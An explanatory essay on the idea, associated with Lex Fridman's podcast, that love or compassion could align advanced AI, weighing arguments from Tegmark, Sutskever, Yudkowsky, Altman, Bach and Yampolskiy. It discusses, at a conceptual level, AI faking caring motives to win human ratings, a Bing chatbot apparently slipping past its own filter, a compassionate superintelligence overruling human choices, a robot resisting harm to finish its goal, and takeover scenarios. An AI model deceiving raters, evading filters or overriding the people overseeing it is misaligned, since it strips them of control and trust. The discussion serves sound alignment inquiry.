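# Lex Fridman's suggestion that love and compassion could align AI

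## What Fridman has said about love and AI

Lex Fridman is a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who works on robotics, autonomous vehicles and how people and robots interact. Most people know him as the host of a long-form interview show. It began in 2018 as the Artificial Intelligence podcast and had more than 35 million listens and views by the end of May 2020, according to its website. Fridman describes the themes of the show, now called *Lex Fridman Podcast*, as "the nature of intelligence, consciousness, love, and power". He often brings up love and compassion with guests who build AI or warn about it. He has become associated with the suggestion that building these qualities into an advanced AI could help align it.

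Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. It matters more as systems become more capable. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do, and superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Either could do harm without being malicious. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, illustrated this in the show's first episode, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Max Tegmark* (2018). He said that people had recently driven a rhinoceros species to extinction because they were more intelligent than the rhinos and had other goals, not because they hated them.

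Developers commonly shape a model's behaviour by having people rate its answers, then adjusting it to produce more of the kind they rate highly. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, outlined a similar method on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Ilya Sutskever*, 2020). Developers would first train one component to learn human judgments about many situations, then give it to a more capable system as its measure of what is good. Sutskever offered this as an example of what developers could do, without committing himself to it.

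Ratings of this kind have a weakness when it comes to love, because raters see only the answers, and a kind sentence can earn a high rating whatever produced it. Care is a motive that makes another's welfare matter for its own sake, and warm words can be produced without it.

### Four claims about love and machines

Talk of love and AI easily runs together four claims, and Fridman's remarks support them to very different degrees.

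- People can love machines. This is a claim about human psychology, and it could hold even if the machine felt nothing.
- Machines can show love, or feel it. Showing is a matter of engineering. Feeling depends on whether a machine can have experiences at all.
- Love is part of what makes a mind valuable. On this view a world of brilliant minds incapable of love would be missing something important.
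- An AI that loves people would be safe. Only this claim concerns alignment, and it is called the safety claim below.

The safety claim does not follow from any of the others. People can grow attached to a device that works against them. A robot can display affection because its designers found that affection sells. Even a mind that truly loves a few people may neglect everyone else.

### From Tegmark to Kuyda, 2018 to 2020

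Love came up in the 2018 conversation with Tegmark when the two discussed a household robot. Tegmark asked whether Fridman would rather have a robot that had real experiences, or one that had none and that its owner could switch off without guilt. Fridman answered, "I would prefer the appearance of consciousness," and then wondered whether the appearance differed from the real thing. Tegmark asked whether it wouldn't be creepy to learn that the robot was just a tape recorder faking its emotions. Fridman compared this to asking, when one partner says "I love you" and the other says it back, "do they really love you back", or are they only saying so? He said it is hard to know the difference from the outside.

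Fridman's exchange with Tegmark bears on whether machines can show or feel love. Fridman's first instinct was that showing it might be enough. Tegmark then asked him to imagine surgery under a drug that paralyses the patient, who feels excruciating pain throughout, followed by a second drug that erases the memory. The patient would behave the same as under ordinary anaesthesia, but hardly anyone would agree to this. Fridman conceded that "experiencing it is a valuable quality", which moves him some way towards the view that inner life, presumably including love, is part of a mind's worth.

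When the same conversation turned to alignment, the two men stopped discussing love. Fridman treated alignment as a drafting problem, which is close to the opposite of relying on love. People would have to formulate their values and "put on paper or in a program" what they wanted. His model was the United States Constitution, which he thought had held up well in some respects and failed miserably in others. Tegmark, not Fridman, made a comparison to family. He said two-year-olds live among people far more intelligent than they are, and it works out because the parents' goals are aligned with the children's.

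Sutskever went further in May 2020. He imagined AGIs acting as chief executives of cities or countries, with the citizens as a board that could dismiss them. Fridman asked whether people would always be able to press the reset button. Sutskever replied that developers could build systems that would want their humans to control them, and compared these systems to parents, who are glad to feed and dress their children. An AGI could have a similarly deep drive, and "the drive will be to help humans flourish". This is the closest these early interviews come to the safety claim, and the idea was Sutskever's. Fridman had said "Wow" to the idea of a machine that wants human control. After the comparison with parents, he changed the subject to power and asked whether Sutskever could bring himself to give up control of an AGI. When he asked a few minutes later how AI values might be aligned with human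 ones, he did not mention love.

Later that year he interviewed Eugenia Kuyda, whose company makes Replika, an app in which users befriend a chatbot. He introduced Lex Fridman Podcast's *Eugenia Kuyda* (2020) by calling deep connection between people and AI systems "a lifelong passion", and later remarked that "people make fun of me because I talk about love all the time". He asked whether AI could relieve loneliness, when the AI most people then encountered, the software that selects social media posts, seemed to be making it worse. Kuyda thought AI was already relieving loneliness. She reported that users felt better after 80% of their conversations with the chatbot, and she described love as deep empathetic understanding combined with "unconditional positive regard".

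Her figure supports the claim that people can become attached to machines and draw comfort from them. It measures how users feel when a conversation ends, so it can't show whether the chatbot has any motive to look after them.

### The Huberman interview

Fridman gave his fullest account of the subject in Huberman Lab's *Dr. Lex Fridman* (19 July 2021), a conversation of almost three hours with Andrew Huberman, a neurobiologist at Stanford. He said he would love to see a robot in every home, "more like a companion, a family member, the way a dog is". It would also speak its owner's language and understand why the owner was excited or hurt. He believed that most people have a loneliness they have not explored, and that AI systems could help them explore it and become "better people towards each other".

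Fridman thought such a bond would depend mainly on shared time. The machine learning systems of 2021 could recognise a table or a face, but they had no good way to remember their experiences with a particular person, and he thought such memory alone "would change everything". He thought people could grow attached even to a refrigerator if it remembered their late-night ice cream after a heartbreak. He also wanted the robot to have its own goals and to be able to say no and even leave. People should own their data and be free to delete it and walk away, he argued, since "the ability to leave is what enables love, I think".

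Nearly all of this concerns people loving machines, as does an experiment he described with some embarrassment. He had made several Roomba vacuum cleaners scream and moan when someone kicked or touched them, and "I felt like they were human, almost immediately". Only the sound had changed, so the story is good evidence of how little it takes to win human sympathy. It also shows why it is risky to infer a machine's motives from its behaviour.

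Fridman was more careful about whether machines can love than his reputation suggests. He had software for legged robots that could "communicate affection in a doglike fashion", which is a claim about showing affection rather than feeling it. He said that learning systems take no pleasure in discovery and that what looks like curiosity is a by-product of the search for a better score. But he expected robots to have rights one day, and he thought a deep relationship with a robot would require people to treat it as an entity that deserves respect.

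Fridman came closest to discussing alignment when he described a personal AI that would guide its owner through social media. Existing platforms maximise engagement, but a system that knew its owner could serve their long-term growth and happiness, and could remind them how bad last week's arguments had felt. It would look after its owner's interests in a modest way, because its designers had given it a better target and more knowledge of the person. Fridman did not say that it would love anyone. He also left the owner to judge what counts as a good life. He said that a contented believer in a flat earth who was becoming a better person should get as much flat-earth material as possible, though he thought it good for people to have their ideas challenged if they wanted that. A friend who cared about the believer might well be less willing to go along with the belief.

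The term "value alignment" comes up elsewhere in the interview, where Fridman was discussing programs that improve by playing against copies of themselves. He found this process exciting so long as people supervised it and made sure that the system's goals matched those of human beings and societies. He did not connect this with love. He thought AI systems that could take control of people's lives were "very, very, very far away", worried more about autonomous weapons, and denied holding a naive vision in which "technology's going to save everybody". He also wished for a robot with its own goals and the freedom to refuse, which would make it a more interesting companion but conflicts with safety as most alignment researchers understand it, because such a robot is harder to control.

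Fridman did not say that love could solve alignment in the Huberman interview or in the 2018 and 2020 remarks quoted above, and he did not raise the idea with Huberman even as a question. As an account of these conversations, that stronger wording is other people's paraphrase, and it combines two subjects that he discussed separately. The chapter list of Lex Fridman Podcast's *Wojciech Zaremba* (2021), an August interview with another co-founder of OpenAI, also has "Love is part of the human condition" and "AI safety" as separate chapters, which begin 35 minutes apart. Huberman Lab's *Essentials* edition of the 2021 talk is a shortened reissue, so it adds no newer statement.

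From 2023 on, several of Fridman's interviews centred on the danger from advanced AI, including the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023). In these interviews, the guests' replies matter as much as his own remarks.

### The case for an AI that cares

The safety claim deserves a better argument than Fridman gave it, and his own account of machine learning provides much of the material for one. Before a machine can learn to do anything well, he said on the Huberman Lab podcast, someone has to write down what "well" means, in effect as an equation. This is hard even for a narrow task. Driving has a published rule book and a clear purpose, but "there's millions of edge cases", situations that the engineers did not expect. Tesla used its cars to find them. When something strange happened on the road, the car sent the data back, people labelled what had occurred, and the company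 retrained the system and sent out a new version.

That method works only if people can learn from failures and tell what went wrong. A superintelligence might make mistakes that can't be undone, leaving no chance to learn from them, and its makers might not understand its actions well enough to label them.

Longer instructions do not obviously help. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Tegmark gave the example of a robot that is sent out to buy food and cook an Italian dinner, and is attacked by a mugger on the way. Nobody told the robot to protect itself, but it cannot cook dinner if it is broken, so its goal gives it a reason to fight back or run. The instructions do not cover how much force it may use. Its owner could add rules about force, bystanders and what to do when the shop is closed, but the list would still leave out something that mattered.

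People deal with this problem constantly, and seldom by writing longer lists. Parents who leave a note for a babysitter mention bedtime and the nut allergy, but not what to do about a gas leak. If there is a leak, a sitter who cares about the children will ignore the bedtime and get them out of the house, because the note was meant to protect their welfare. A sitter who cares also has no use for loopholes in the instructions, which someone who merely obeys them might look for.

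The comparison with parents involves a great difference in power, which the babysitter comparison lacks. A two-year-old cannot make rules for its parents, check whether they comply or punish them if they do not. Most children nevertheless do well, largely because their parents want them to. If people ever become unable to supervise or overpower a superintelligence, its own motives may be the only protection they have left. A caring system would also not need a finished theory of human values. Parents manage without one by watching the child, noticing when they have misjudged something, and trying again.

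Others have discussed the same question without Fridman. *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?*, a Cognitive Revolution episode with Emmett Shear of the company Softmax and Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, considers what would change if advanced AIs were beings with their own values rather than tools. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the machine learning researcher Joel Lehman has discussed whether machines can love and care.

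For the argument to work, "care" must mean more than a warm manner, since the babysitter's tone of voice would not rescue anyone. It must be a motive that covers everyone the system could affect and lasts as the system grows more capable. Tegmark similarly said that an AGI must come to understand human goals, adopt them and then retain them. Evolution gave human parents much of their concern for their children, but an AI's developers would have to produce such concern deliberately. Sutskever said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he believed "with high conviction" that they could.

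## Yudkowsky's case against relying on compassion

Eliezer Yudkowsky is a writer and researcher who has worked since 2001 on what is now called alignment. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he says he "more or less founded the field". He thinks a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. He explained why at length in episode *#368* of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI's language model GPT-4.

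Fridman mentioned compassion in a thought experiment while describing his own character, not proposing a way to align AI. Yudkowsky's reply still challenges the claim that compassion could make AI safe, because he grants that the compassion is real.

### A compassionate mind among slow aliens

Yudkowsky wanted to convey what a large gap in intelligence would be like. Because a mind far cleverer than any human is hard to picture, he asked Fridman to imagine being the powerful mind himself, thinking at the speed of a computer in a world that belonged to aliens. The aliens were less intelligent than Fridman and so slow that they would hardly seem to move.

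The aliens also kept factory farms. Fridman said that he had "a general compassion for living beings". Yudkowsky replied that because Fridman was "nicer than they are", he would want to close the farms that the aliens wanted to keep.

Fridman can be kind and sincere in this story. He wants to change the aliens' world because he cares about the creatures in it, and he is fast and clever enough to succeed. The aliens lose control of part of their society to someone with better motives than theirs. In the real case, people would be in the position of the slow aliens, and people keep factory farms. A powerful AI with Fridman's compassion would have the same reason to close them whether or not voters agreed, and it might well object to other human practices too.

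This poses a problem for the argument for a caring AI, which needed a motive covering everyone the system could affect. If "everyone" includes farm animals, care brings the system into conflict with the people who eat them. Developers could avoid that conflict by limiting care to human beings, but they would then be deciding in advance whose welfare counts, the kind of question that care was supposed to spare them from settling.

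Fridman answered that one should be careful when changing a complex system. That is sensible, since a newcomer who closed the farms overnight might not know what else depended on them. But such caution restrains a powerful mind only while it is unsure of the consequences, and a superintelligence that could predict them well would have less reason to wait. Caution also does not give the aliens any right to decide for themselves. A mind that respected such a right would try to persuade them and would accept losing the argument. This respect is a separate motive from compassion, and the two can conflict, because animals keep suffering while the mind tries to persuade the aliens. In an online discussion of the episode, one listener wondered why software that never ages would be impatient with slow aliens, and the animals' suffering is one possible reason.

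The story is a limited argument against the safety claim. Aliens who lost their farms but kept their lives and most of their freedom would be far better off than the people in Yudkowsky's forecast. Parents, whom Tegmark and Sutskever both took as a model, overrule small children every day, and the children usually do well. So compassion would not make an AI obedient, but people might still be safe with a compassionate AI. Yudkowsky expects something much worse because he doubts that developers can make an AI compassionate.

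### Earning the thumbs-up

Yudkowsky told Fridman a story about the chatbot in Bing, Microsoft's search engine. A user wrote that their child had fallen ill after eating green potatoes. The chatbot identified solanine poisoning and told the user to call an ambulance. The user replied that they could not afford one, and that if it was the child's time to go, that was God's will. The chatbot then ended the discussion with a stock message. But the replies it suggested for the user to click on included a plea not to give up on the child, because doctors can treat the poisoning if they catch it early.

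This looks like an AI getting around a filter because it cared, but a good predictor of human writing might also produce the same words as the next part of a story about a dying child. The words alone aren't enough to tell which it was.

Training from human ratings does not settle the question either, for reasons Yudkowsky gave on the Lex Fridman Podcast while discussing a different point. Rewarding answers that raters approve works well when they can recognise success, as in chess, where anyone can see who won. When they can't, training rewards whatever convinces them, and a more capable system will be better at convincing them. Yudkowsky thinks people are often in this position, since they already struggle to judge which expert is right when, for example, he and Paul Christiano, a more hopeful alignment researcher, disagree.

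Yudkowsky was arguing against the hope that AI systems could do alignment research for people, but his point applies to love with little change, since a kind answer can earn a thumbs-up whatever the motive behind it. He also expects the problem to grow with capability. Strong systems can fake good motives more convincingly than weak ones, so developers can infer less about a system's motives from its good behaviour just as those motives become more important.

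Several listeners were unconvinced. One pointed out that an AI asked for the cube root of 148,877 can earn a thumbs-up only by answering 53, because anyone can check the answer. The same listener imagined the Wright brothers asking an AI how wings produce lift and getting a partial explanation that was just good enough to please them. They would build something, find that the explanation fell short, and come back with better questions. Another listener thought Yudkowsky contradicted himself by holding both that checking a solution is easier than finding one and that people could not check an AI's solutions to alignment.

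The first two examples depend on a test outside the conversation, such as multiplying numbers or putting a wing in the wind. The equivalent test for love would be to watch how a system treats people when it has nothing to gain from treating them well and nobody can stop it. Yudkowsky argues that people could run that test on a superintelligence only once. He compared this with the early history of AI, a field that dates from 1956 and whose researchers needed decades of failure to make progress. He said everyone would be dead if human survival had depended on those researchers succeeding at the first attempt.

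### Choosing love and instilling it

Yudkowsky divides alignment into two problems. Inner alignment means getting a system to want what its makers intended it to want. Outer alignment means choosing a goal that would be good if achieved. He holds that developers must solve inner alignment first, because choosing a good goal doesn't help if they can't give the system any particular goal.

Yudkowsky's example was the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns the world into paperclips. In the popular version, a factory owner asks for paperclips and gets far too many. This is a failure of outer alignment, because the machine pursues the goal it was given and that goal was foolish. Yudkowsky told Fridman that in the original story, nobody had asked for paperclips. The makers had lost control of the system's goals, and it ended up pursuing tiny molecular shapes of no value to anyone.

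The proposal that AI should love people answers the outer alignment question of what an AI should value, and answers it quite well. Yudkowsky can accept that and still object that developers who tried to instil love would end up with something else. He was not talking about love when he distinguished outer from inner alignment, but the distinction supports a stronger objection to the proposal than his thought experiment about slow aliens does.

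Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book with Yudkowsky on the danger, made the same argument when they appeared on Sam Harris's podcast Making Sense. Soares said it was too early to argue about where to point a superintelligence, because "no one is anywhere near close to pointing these things" in a way that would last as the system matured. If he is right, the choice between love, obedience and a written constitution makes little practical difference yet.

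Yudkowsky also has an older complaint about the choice of goal. According to *The penultimate book of rationality* (2018), a blog post about his essays, he objected to people who believe they have found one simple principle that will make a superintelligence turn out fine. Human values are complicated, and leaving one out could be catastrophic. An AI built to maximise only love might keep everyone in permanent mutual devotion, with no privacy and nothing left to find out. The complaint is fair when love is treated as a simple principle, but it has less force if the AI is motivated by care for people, since people who care about a friend take an interest in whatever the friend values, including things they would never have thought of themselves. A developer would still have to produce that motive in the right form.

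### What evolution selected for

Yudkowsky's main evidence that an optimising process can miss its target comes from human evolution. Natural selection favours genes that get more copies of themselves into later generations, partly through relatives who share them. Biologists call this inclusive genetic fitness. Selection has shaped humans by this standard throughout their existence, yet hardly anybody wants genetic fitness for its own sake. People use contraception and devote their lives to music or to strangers. They came to want love, art and justice, which at most helped their ancestors to reproduce.

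Yudkowsky gave a second example on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Some early biologists expected animals to breed less when food was short, for the good of the group. When selection did act on whole groups, the animals killed female young instead, which also kept numbers down but was not the solution the biologists had hoped for. He concluded that people should not expect an optimising process to find the solution they consider decent just because that solution would work.

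He aimed these examples at AI training in general, but they also bear on love, which is one of evolution's accidents. A supporter of Fridman's idea could argue that if a process with no concern for anybody's welfare produced parental love, developers who are trying to produce it should have a better chance. Yudkowsky would draw the opposite lesson, because love emerged in animals with helpless young and long lives among relatives, and a different process working on different material would probably produce different accidents. One listener summarised his view as having to hope that training makes exactly the same mistake evolution did, when it could make many others.

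Quintin Pope disputes the analogy in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a reply to another of Yudkowsky's interviews. Pope argues that evolution changed genes rather than adjusting brains directly, and that people then learned what to want from what they found rewarding during their own lives. Developers work on the model itself and choose what to reward, so he draws the practical lesson "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". A reader asked what would happen if somebody rewarded bad actions on purpose. The thumbs-up argument raises another problem, since raters may reward a bad action that they mistake for a good one. Pope's objection weakens the inference from evolution to AI, but developers still have to tell real care from a convincing show of it.

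### Raised on human writing

Late in the interview, Fridman asked whether the enormous quantity of human writing that language models learn from had a deep humanness in it. Yudkowsky called the writing a mere shadow of humanness. Fridman wondered if it might be a Jungian shadow, which in Carl Jung's psychology is the hidden part of a personality. They were discussing human nature as a whole, but love is an obvious part of what Fridman hoped a model might pick up.

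Yudkowsky agreed that an alien who read all this writing would get a good idea of what people are like inside, but he denied that a system trained to predict the next word must become like a person. He imagined being sent to a distant galaxy whose inhabitants were much less intelligent than he was. He could learn to predict and even imitate them, and they might see something of their own nature in his performance. They would be seeing his understanding of them, which would not make him similar to them. He used the phrase "alien actress" for this kind of mind behind a chatbot's human manner.

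A listener replied that such an AI would have been "raised" by humans on nothing but human material, so the simplest guess was that it would turn out very human. The listener thought the slow-aliens story took strangeness for granted, and that a fairer version would put the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann, greatly sped up, in a world of ordinary people. Even an army of von Neumanns who disapproved of factory farming, the listener argued, would probably not try to kill everyone. The listener also thought the training method should make little difference, since different methods for finding the highest point of a curve tend to find the same point.

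Others answered that those methods usually find only a nearby peak, and which one they find depends on where they start. Two quite different minds might therefore predict human writing equally well. One person replied that most possible minds are unlike human ones, and that human minds came from a particular evolutionary history that AI does not share. This person conceded that an AI made by people would not be a random pick from all possible minds, but said nobody knew how to steer the choice. The original listener argued, with some support, that the qualities people care about in themselves have grown stronger as culture and science have advanced, so further optimisation from a human starting point might strengthen them again.

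Yudkowsky had addressed the idea of raising an AI like a child years before. *The penultimate book of rationality* calls the error the "detached lever fallacy". A lever works because of the machinery behind it, and it would do nothing if someone broke it off and took it home. His example of such a lever is loving parents, who affect a child because the child is born with a brain that responds to affection. A machine without anything similar might take in the same treatment as more data.

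Yudkowsky's argument shows that training on human writing need not produce a humanlike mind, but not that it is unlikely to. His own record gives some reason for doubt. He admitted to Fridman that he had not expected the existing kind of model to reach GPT-4's abilities when given far more computing power. Since he misjudged what text prediction could do, he might also misjudge what sort of mind it produces, though he could be wrong in either direction.

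Yudkowsky suggested an experiment on the related subject of consciousness. Developers could remove every discussion of consciousness from the training data, train a new model on the rest, and question it. He did not think the answers would be conclusive. A similar experiment for love would be harder to run, because removing all affection from human writing would leave little to train on.

### Where Yudkowsky looks for kindness

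One of the few hopeful courses Yudkowsky described on the Lex Fridman Podcast was a crash programme to make people intelligent enough to solve alignment. He said that people already start from a frame that produces niceness, while a system trained from scratch does not. He is therefore willing to rely on compassion in minds that already have it. The slow-aliens story also applies to these enhanced people, who could outthink everyone else and might disapprove of how others live, although they would have grown up among the people they might be tempted to overrule.

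Yudkowsky also seems close to Fridman on what makes a mind valuable. He feared that a highly efficient AI might have a model of itself but no pleasure, pain, emotion or wonder, and on the Lex Fridman Podcast he treated this as losing what makes existence meaningful. The episode's chapter on love comes at the end, more than an hour and a half after the chapter on alignment finishes.

In Modern Wisdom's *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* (October 2025), Yudkowsky returned to the subject of benevolence and rejected the belief that greater intelligence naturally leads to it. He also objected that AI companies grow their systems without being able to read what is inside them, a problem developers would face if they tried to build kindness in.

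## How Tegmark, Altman, Bach and Yampolskiy answered

Max Tegmark shared much of Yudkowsky's alarm when he returned to Fridman's show in April 2023. He recorded the interview hours before the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. He argued that safety research was falling behind capability research and that a pause was the only chance to catch up.

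As in 2018, Tegmark worried less about malice than about harm done by accident or in pursuit of some other goal. He also observed that people and animals have usually fared badly once nobody needed them. Horses were everywhere until the car arrived, and then their owners had little reason to keep them. The example could support the safety claim. If machines come to do all the work, people will be in the horses' position, and an AI that cared about people would have a reason to look after them even if they were no longer useful.

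Tegmark's own remedies were more technical. He wanted powerful AI systems to supply proofs about their own workings, which a simpler program could check, because checking a mathematical proof is much easier than finding one. This was still a rough idea, and it would be hard to apply to love, because a proof needs an exact statement of what it is proving. An engineer can state exactly that a program never sends data to an outside address, but nobody has defined as exactly what it means for a program to care about someone. Tegmark also wanted researchers to train models to hesitate and ask for feedback before acting. A good carer does the same, and developers could reward the habit without settling whether the model cared about anybody.

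The Lex Fridman Podcast's chapter list for the episode shows almost half an hour on "Maintaining control" and about nine minutes on consciousness, but no chapter on love or compassion.

### Altman: a tool and not a creature

In March 2023, Fridman asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, "What if it's capable of love?" The question appears in The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*. Fridman then immediately asked whether people would have romantic relationships with GPT, as in the film *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his computer's operating system. So he was asking about romance, not suggesting love as a way to align AI.

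Fridman was responding to Altman's view that people should understand that AI "is a tool and not a creature". Altman had never felt inclined to call OpenAI's systems anything but "it", and he thought it dangerous to treat a tool as if it were alive. Fridman, who said he anthropomorphised "aggressively", thought a tool that behaved somewhat like a creature could be easier to use, provided its makers were open about it. But he said the main danger was that a more creature-like system could manipulate people's emotions more easily. Altman added that people might rely on it for things it could not do.

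The suggestion that love and compassion could make AI safe hardly applies if AI is a tool, because a tool needs no motives and any compassion has to come from its user. That view becomes harder to hold as AI systems make more decisions for themselves. Altman did not think existing methods would be enough for such systems. He told Fridman that nobody had "yet discovered a way to align a super powerful system".

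Altman said the bias that made him most nervous was that of the people who rate a model's answers. Fridman suggested choosing raters partly for how well they could empathise with other people's experiences, and Altman replied, "That's a big one." This is a sensible way to improve the ratings, though the compassion would belong to the raters rather than the model.

Fridman also brought up the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an AGI should always remain somewhat uncertain. He asked whether engineers could build in this humility, adding, "You can put a romantic word to it." Altman said that the details of the definitions mattered but that, as he understood the words, they could. So Fridman did propose to Altman that engineers make an AI safer by giving it a virtue, but he chose humility. Humility may be the better choice for the problem that Yudkowsky's slow aliens raised, since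 a mind that doubts its own judgment has some reason not to interfere with other people's farms.

Altman and Fridman also discussed how to tell whether a machine is conscious. Altman had heard from Sutskever of an experiment like Yudkowsky's, in which developers would describe consciousness to the model and see whether it recognised the description at once. Fridman thought this tested knowledge of facts more than feeling. He preferred a moment in the film *Ex Machina* when the escaping machine smiles with nobody there to see it. Such a smile is better evidence of feeling than one meant for a customer, just as kindness is better evidence when there is nothing to gain from it. In the film, however, the director decided what the smile meant.

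When Fridman asked about Yudkowsky's warnings, Altman accepted that there was some chance they were right. He proposed releasing systems early, learning from their faults and limiting the situations where developers have only one attempt. To choose the values, he imagined everyone on Earth debating the limits of AI in something like the United States Constitutional Convention, which was also Fridman's model in 2018. He complained that when people talk about aligning AI with human values, they often mean the values "that I approve of". The same could happen with love, since a strict parent and a permissive one may both love a child but disagree about nearly everything the child should do.

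Altman returned a year later, and Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman* (March 2024) opens with his prediction that the road to AGI would be "a giant power struggle". Fridman asked Altman whether he trusted himself with that much power.

### Bach's proposal to formalise love

Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist and AI researcher, gave the most developed answer in favour of love, and he raised the subject unprompted. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Joscha Bach* (2023), he described stages of human maturity, adapted from the psychologist Robert Kegan, and matched each with a different worry about AI. In his account, people who take their opinions from their group worry that an AI will have the wrong opinions. People who reason for themselves worry that it will have the wrong goal and turn them into paperclips. The few who go further and see that they can choose their own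 identity and values worry that AI will not become "enlightened fast enough".

Bach's argument starts from an AI that can rewrite its own code. Such a system could turn itself into anything possible, perhaps something like a control system for the whole planet. People could not fix its values by training it on human ratings, or rely on a bargain to live alongside it, so it would have to "share purposes with us". Bach thought the system would probably have to be conscious to do this, since it could then relate to the way people exist. It would also need to be inclined to build "shared agency", as people do when they act together without tracking who owes what. He concluded that researchers should work out "how to formalize love, how to understand love, and how to build it" into machines that are about to become smarter than people.

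This is very close to the suggestion that people attribute to Fridman. Fridman replied that it was a good opportunity to "sneak up to the idea of enlightenment" and began reading out Bach's social media posts about consciousness. He did not ask what Bach meant by love or how to formalise it.

Bach never defined "love", but other remarks in the interview indicate what he meant. He was lonely as a child, and he described the friends he eventually found as people who treat each other "as if they're around with each other for eternity". He also talked about agents playing longer or shorter games. A cancer plays a shorter game than the body it lives in, and by winning it usually kills the body and itself. Bach wanted to build agents that play the longest game possible. Love, on this reading, is an open-ended commitment to shared purposes, regardless of what each side gets in return. It would extend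 to Tegmark's horses, whose relationship with their owners ended when the horses had nothing left to trade.

Ratings cannot fix the values of an AI that rewrites itself, and Bach's own premises make it unclear why love would be any more permanent. He said that people who understand how their minds produce pain, pleasure, fear and love can "take charge of this", and he expected an advanced AI to reach that point quickly. It would then keep its love only if it chose to. Bach may have been relying on consciousness to give it a reason to do so. He said that he cared morally only about conscious agents, and he hoped that an AI would regard consciousness as important too. That would give a conscious AI a reason to value people, which it might still accept after examining it. But people are conscious and often treat other conscious creatures badly, including farm animals.

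Bach was also less attached to humanity's survival than most people who want a loving AI would be. When Fridman asked about Yudkowsky, Bach said he took the warnings seriously and found many of the replies to them unconvincing. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about what matters. "I don't think that life on earth is about humans," he said, describing Yudkowsky as wedded to "a very narrow human aesthetic". He compared people who want to stop AI to fungi holding a meeting to regulate photosynthesis because plants might displace them. He thought people might become part of something larger if they were lucky.

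Fridman tested this by offering Bach an imaginary red button that would upload his mind and end his present sense of identity. Bach said he would press it if not for his wife, children and friends, and that even these responsibilities were "negotiable to some degree". Fridman, defending love as attachment to particular people, objected, "But isn't this everything? This love you have for other humans". Bach answered that it was not, because he could identify with many other things, including a mind made up of all life on Earth.

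The disagreement matters for safety. A parent's love would give an AI a reason to keep people alive and let them remain who they are. An AI with Bach's kind of love might share a purpose with conscious life in general and still accept human extinction, as long as something more interesting followed. But Bach said that the futures he would welcome depended on the perspective he was taking, and that he spent most of his life in the perspective of a human being.

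He called language models golems, machines that carry out a task with "nobody home". One might say something shocking to a child because it does not know whom it is talking to. He suggested instead starting from scratch with a small system, perhaps about as complex as a cat, whose resources researchers could limit, and studying how it became aware of itself. They could then learn from failures while the consequences were small. If the system grew attached to its keepers, that would be interesting, but researchers still would not know what a mind able to edit its own attachments would do.

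The host of The Inside View began *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI* by promising not to ask Bach what love is. Bach thought AGI was hard to predict but likely to turn out well, and said he did not know why he should be afraid of it.

### Yampolskiy and the perpetual safety machine

Roman Yampolskiy, a researcher in AI safety and security, thinks AGI will almost certainly destroy human civilisation eventually. In *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* (Lex Fridman Podcast, 2024), Fridman asked how likely this was within a hundred years. Yampolskiy compared controlling a superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he considered as impossible as perpetual motion. He said developers might do well with the next few models, but the systems would keep learning, modifying themselves and meeting people who wanted to misuse them. Like Yudkowsky, he thought developers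 would get only one attempt. They would have to write the most complex software ever and have it run without bugs for a century.

Fridman suggested that people could anticipate the dangers and defend against them, as they do in computer security. Yampolskiy agreed that this would work for a while, but said that the gap in intelligence would eventually become too large and that an attacker needs to find only one weakness among endless possibilities. He said that squirrels planning to kill humans would never think of the methods that humans could.

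This reasoning would apply equally to an AI built to be loving, but it assumes that a single flaw is fatal. A caring AI might repair its own bugs, as parents correct their mistakes, but if the bug were in its caring, it might see nothing to repair. The comparison with perpetual motion is also stronger than Yampolskiy's evidence supports. The laws of physics rule out perpetual motion machines, whereas his evidence was that, as far as he knew, someone had managed to misuse every existing model.

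Fridman asked Yampolskiy whether AI could follow the values of billions of people. Neither mentioned love in this exchange, but Yampolskiy's answer bears directly on Bach's proposal. He said that people do not agree on ethics, so even a developer who could program values into a machine would not know which to choose. He also had not seen anyone turn instructions such as "make it good" into something a programmer could use. He called them "words, which pack a lot". Love is another such word, and Bach left the task of formalising it to future research.

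To get around the disagreement, Yampolskiy proposed giving everyone a personal virtual universe, run according to that person's wishes. The AI would then have to satisfy one person at a time instead of eight billion at once. Love between two people is similar in that it depends on knowing one person well. But Yampolskiy warned that anyone who seeks happiness by tampering with the brain's reward system may end up "blissing out a little too much". An AI devoted to its owner's happiness would have to understand why this is a bad way to achieve it.

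He also counted among the bad outcomes a future in which people are safe and well looked after but decide nothing, "like animals in a zoo". An AI that loved people might still bring about such a future.

### Feeling, behaviour and shared purpose

The guests were talking about different things, so their answers can't be counted for or against a single proposal. In 2018, Tegmark was most interested in love as a feeling and asked whether a robot's affection would be real. The safety measures he recommended in 2023 did not involve feeling, and a proof about what a program does would not show whether it feels anything.

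Fridman meant romantic love when he spoke with Altman. The closest thing to love that Altman described in OpenAI's own systems was a pattern of behaviour. Human ratings made a model easier to use, and when Fridman said it seemed to be on the same page as its user, Altman replied, "It's trying to help you." Fridman called this "the feeling of alignment", a phrase that describes the user's experience rather than the system's motives.

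Bach used "love" to mean a shared purpose, and he was the only one of the four to present it as something AI would need for people to coexist with AI. Yampolskiy did not define love, but his view of values implies that a developer would need an exact definition before trying to build it into AI.

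## Whether training can make an AI care, and whether care would be enough

Some leading AI researchers have argued for a caring AI more directly than Fridman did. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his early work on AI, proposed building AI with "maternal instincts" so that it would care deeply about people. He made the proposal in his keynote at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 (Shibu, 2025, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Says Artificial Intelligence Needs Programming With ‘Maternal Instincts’*).

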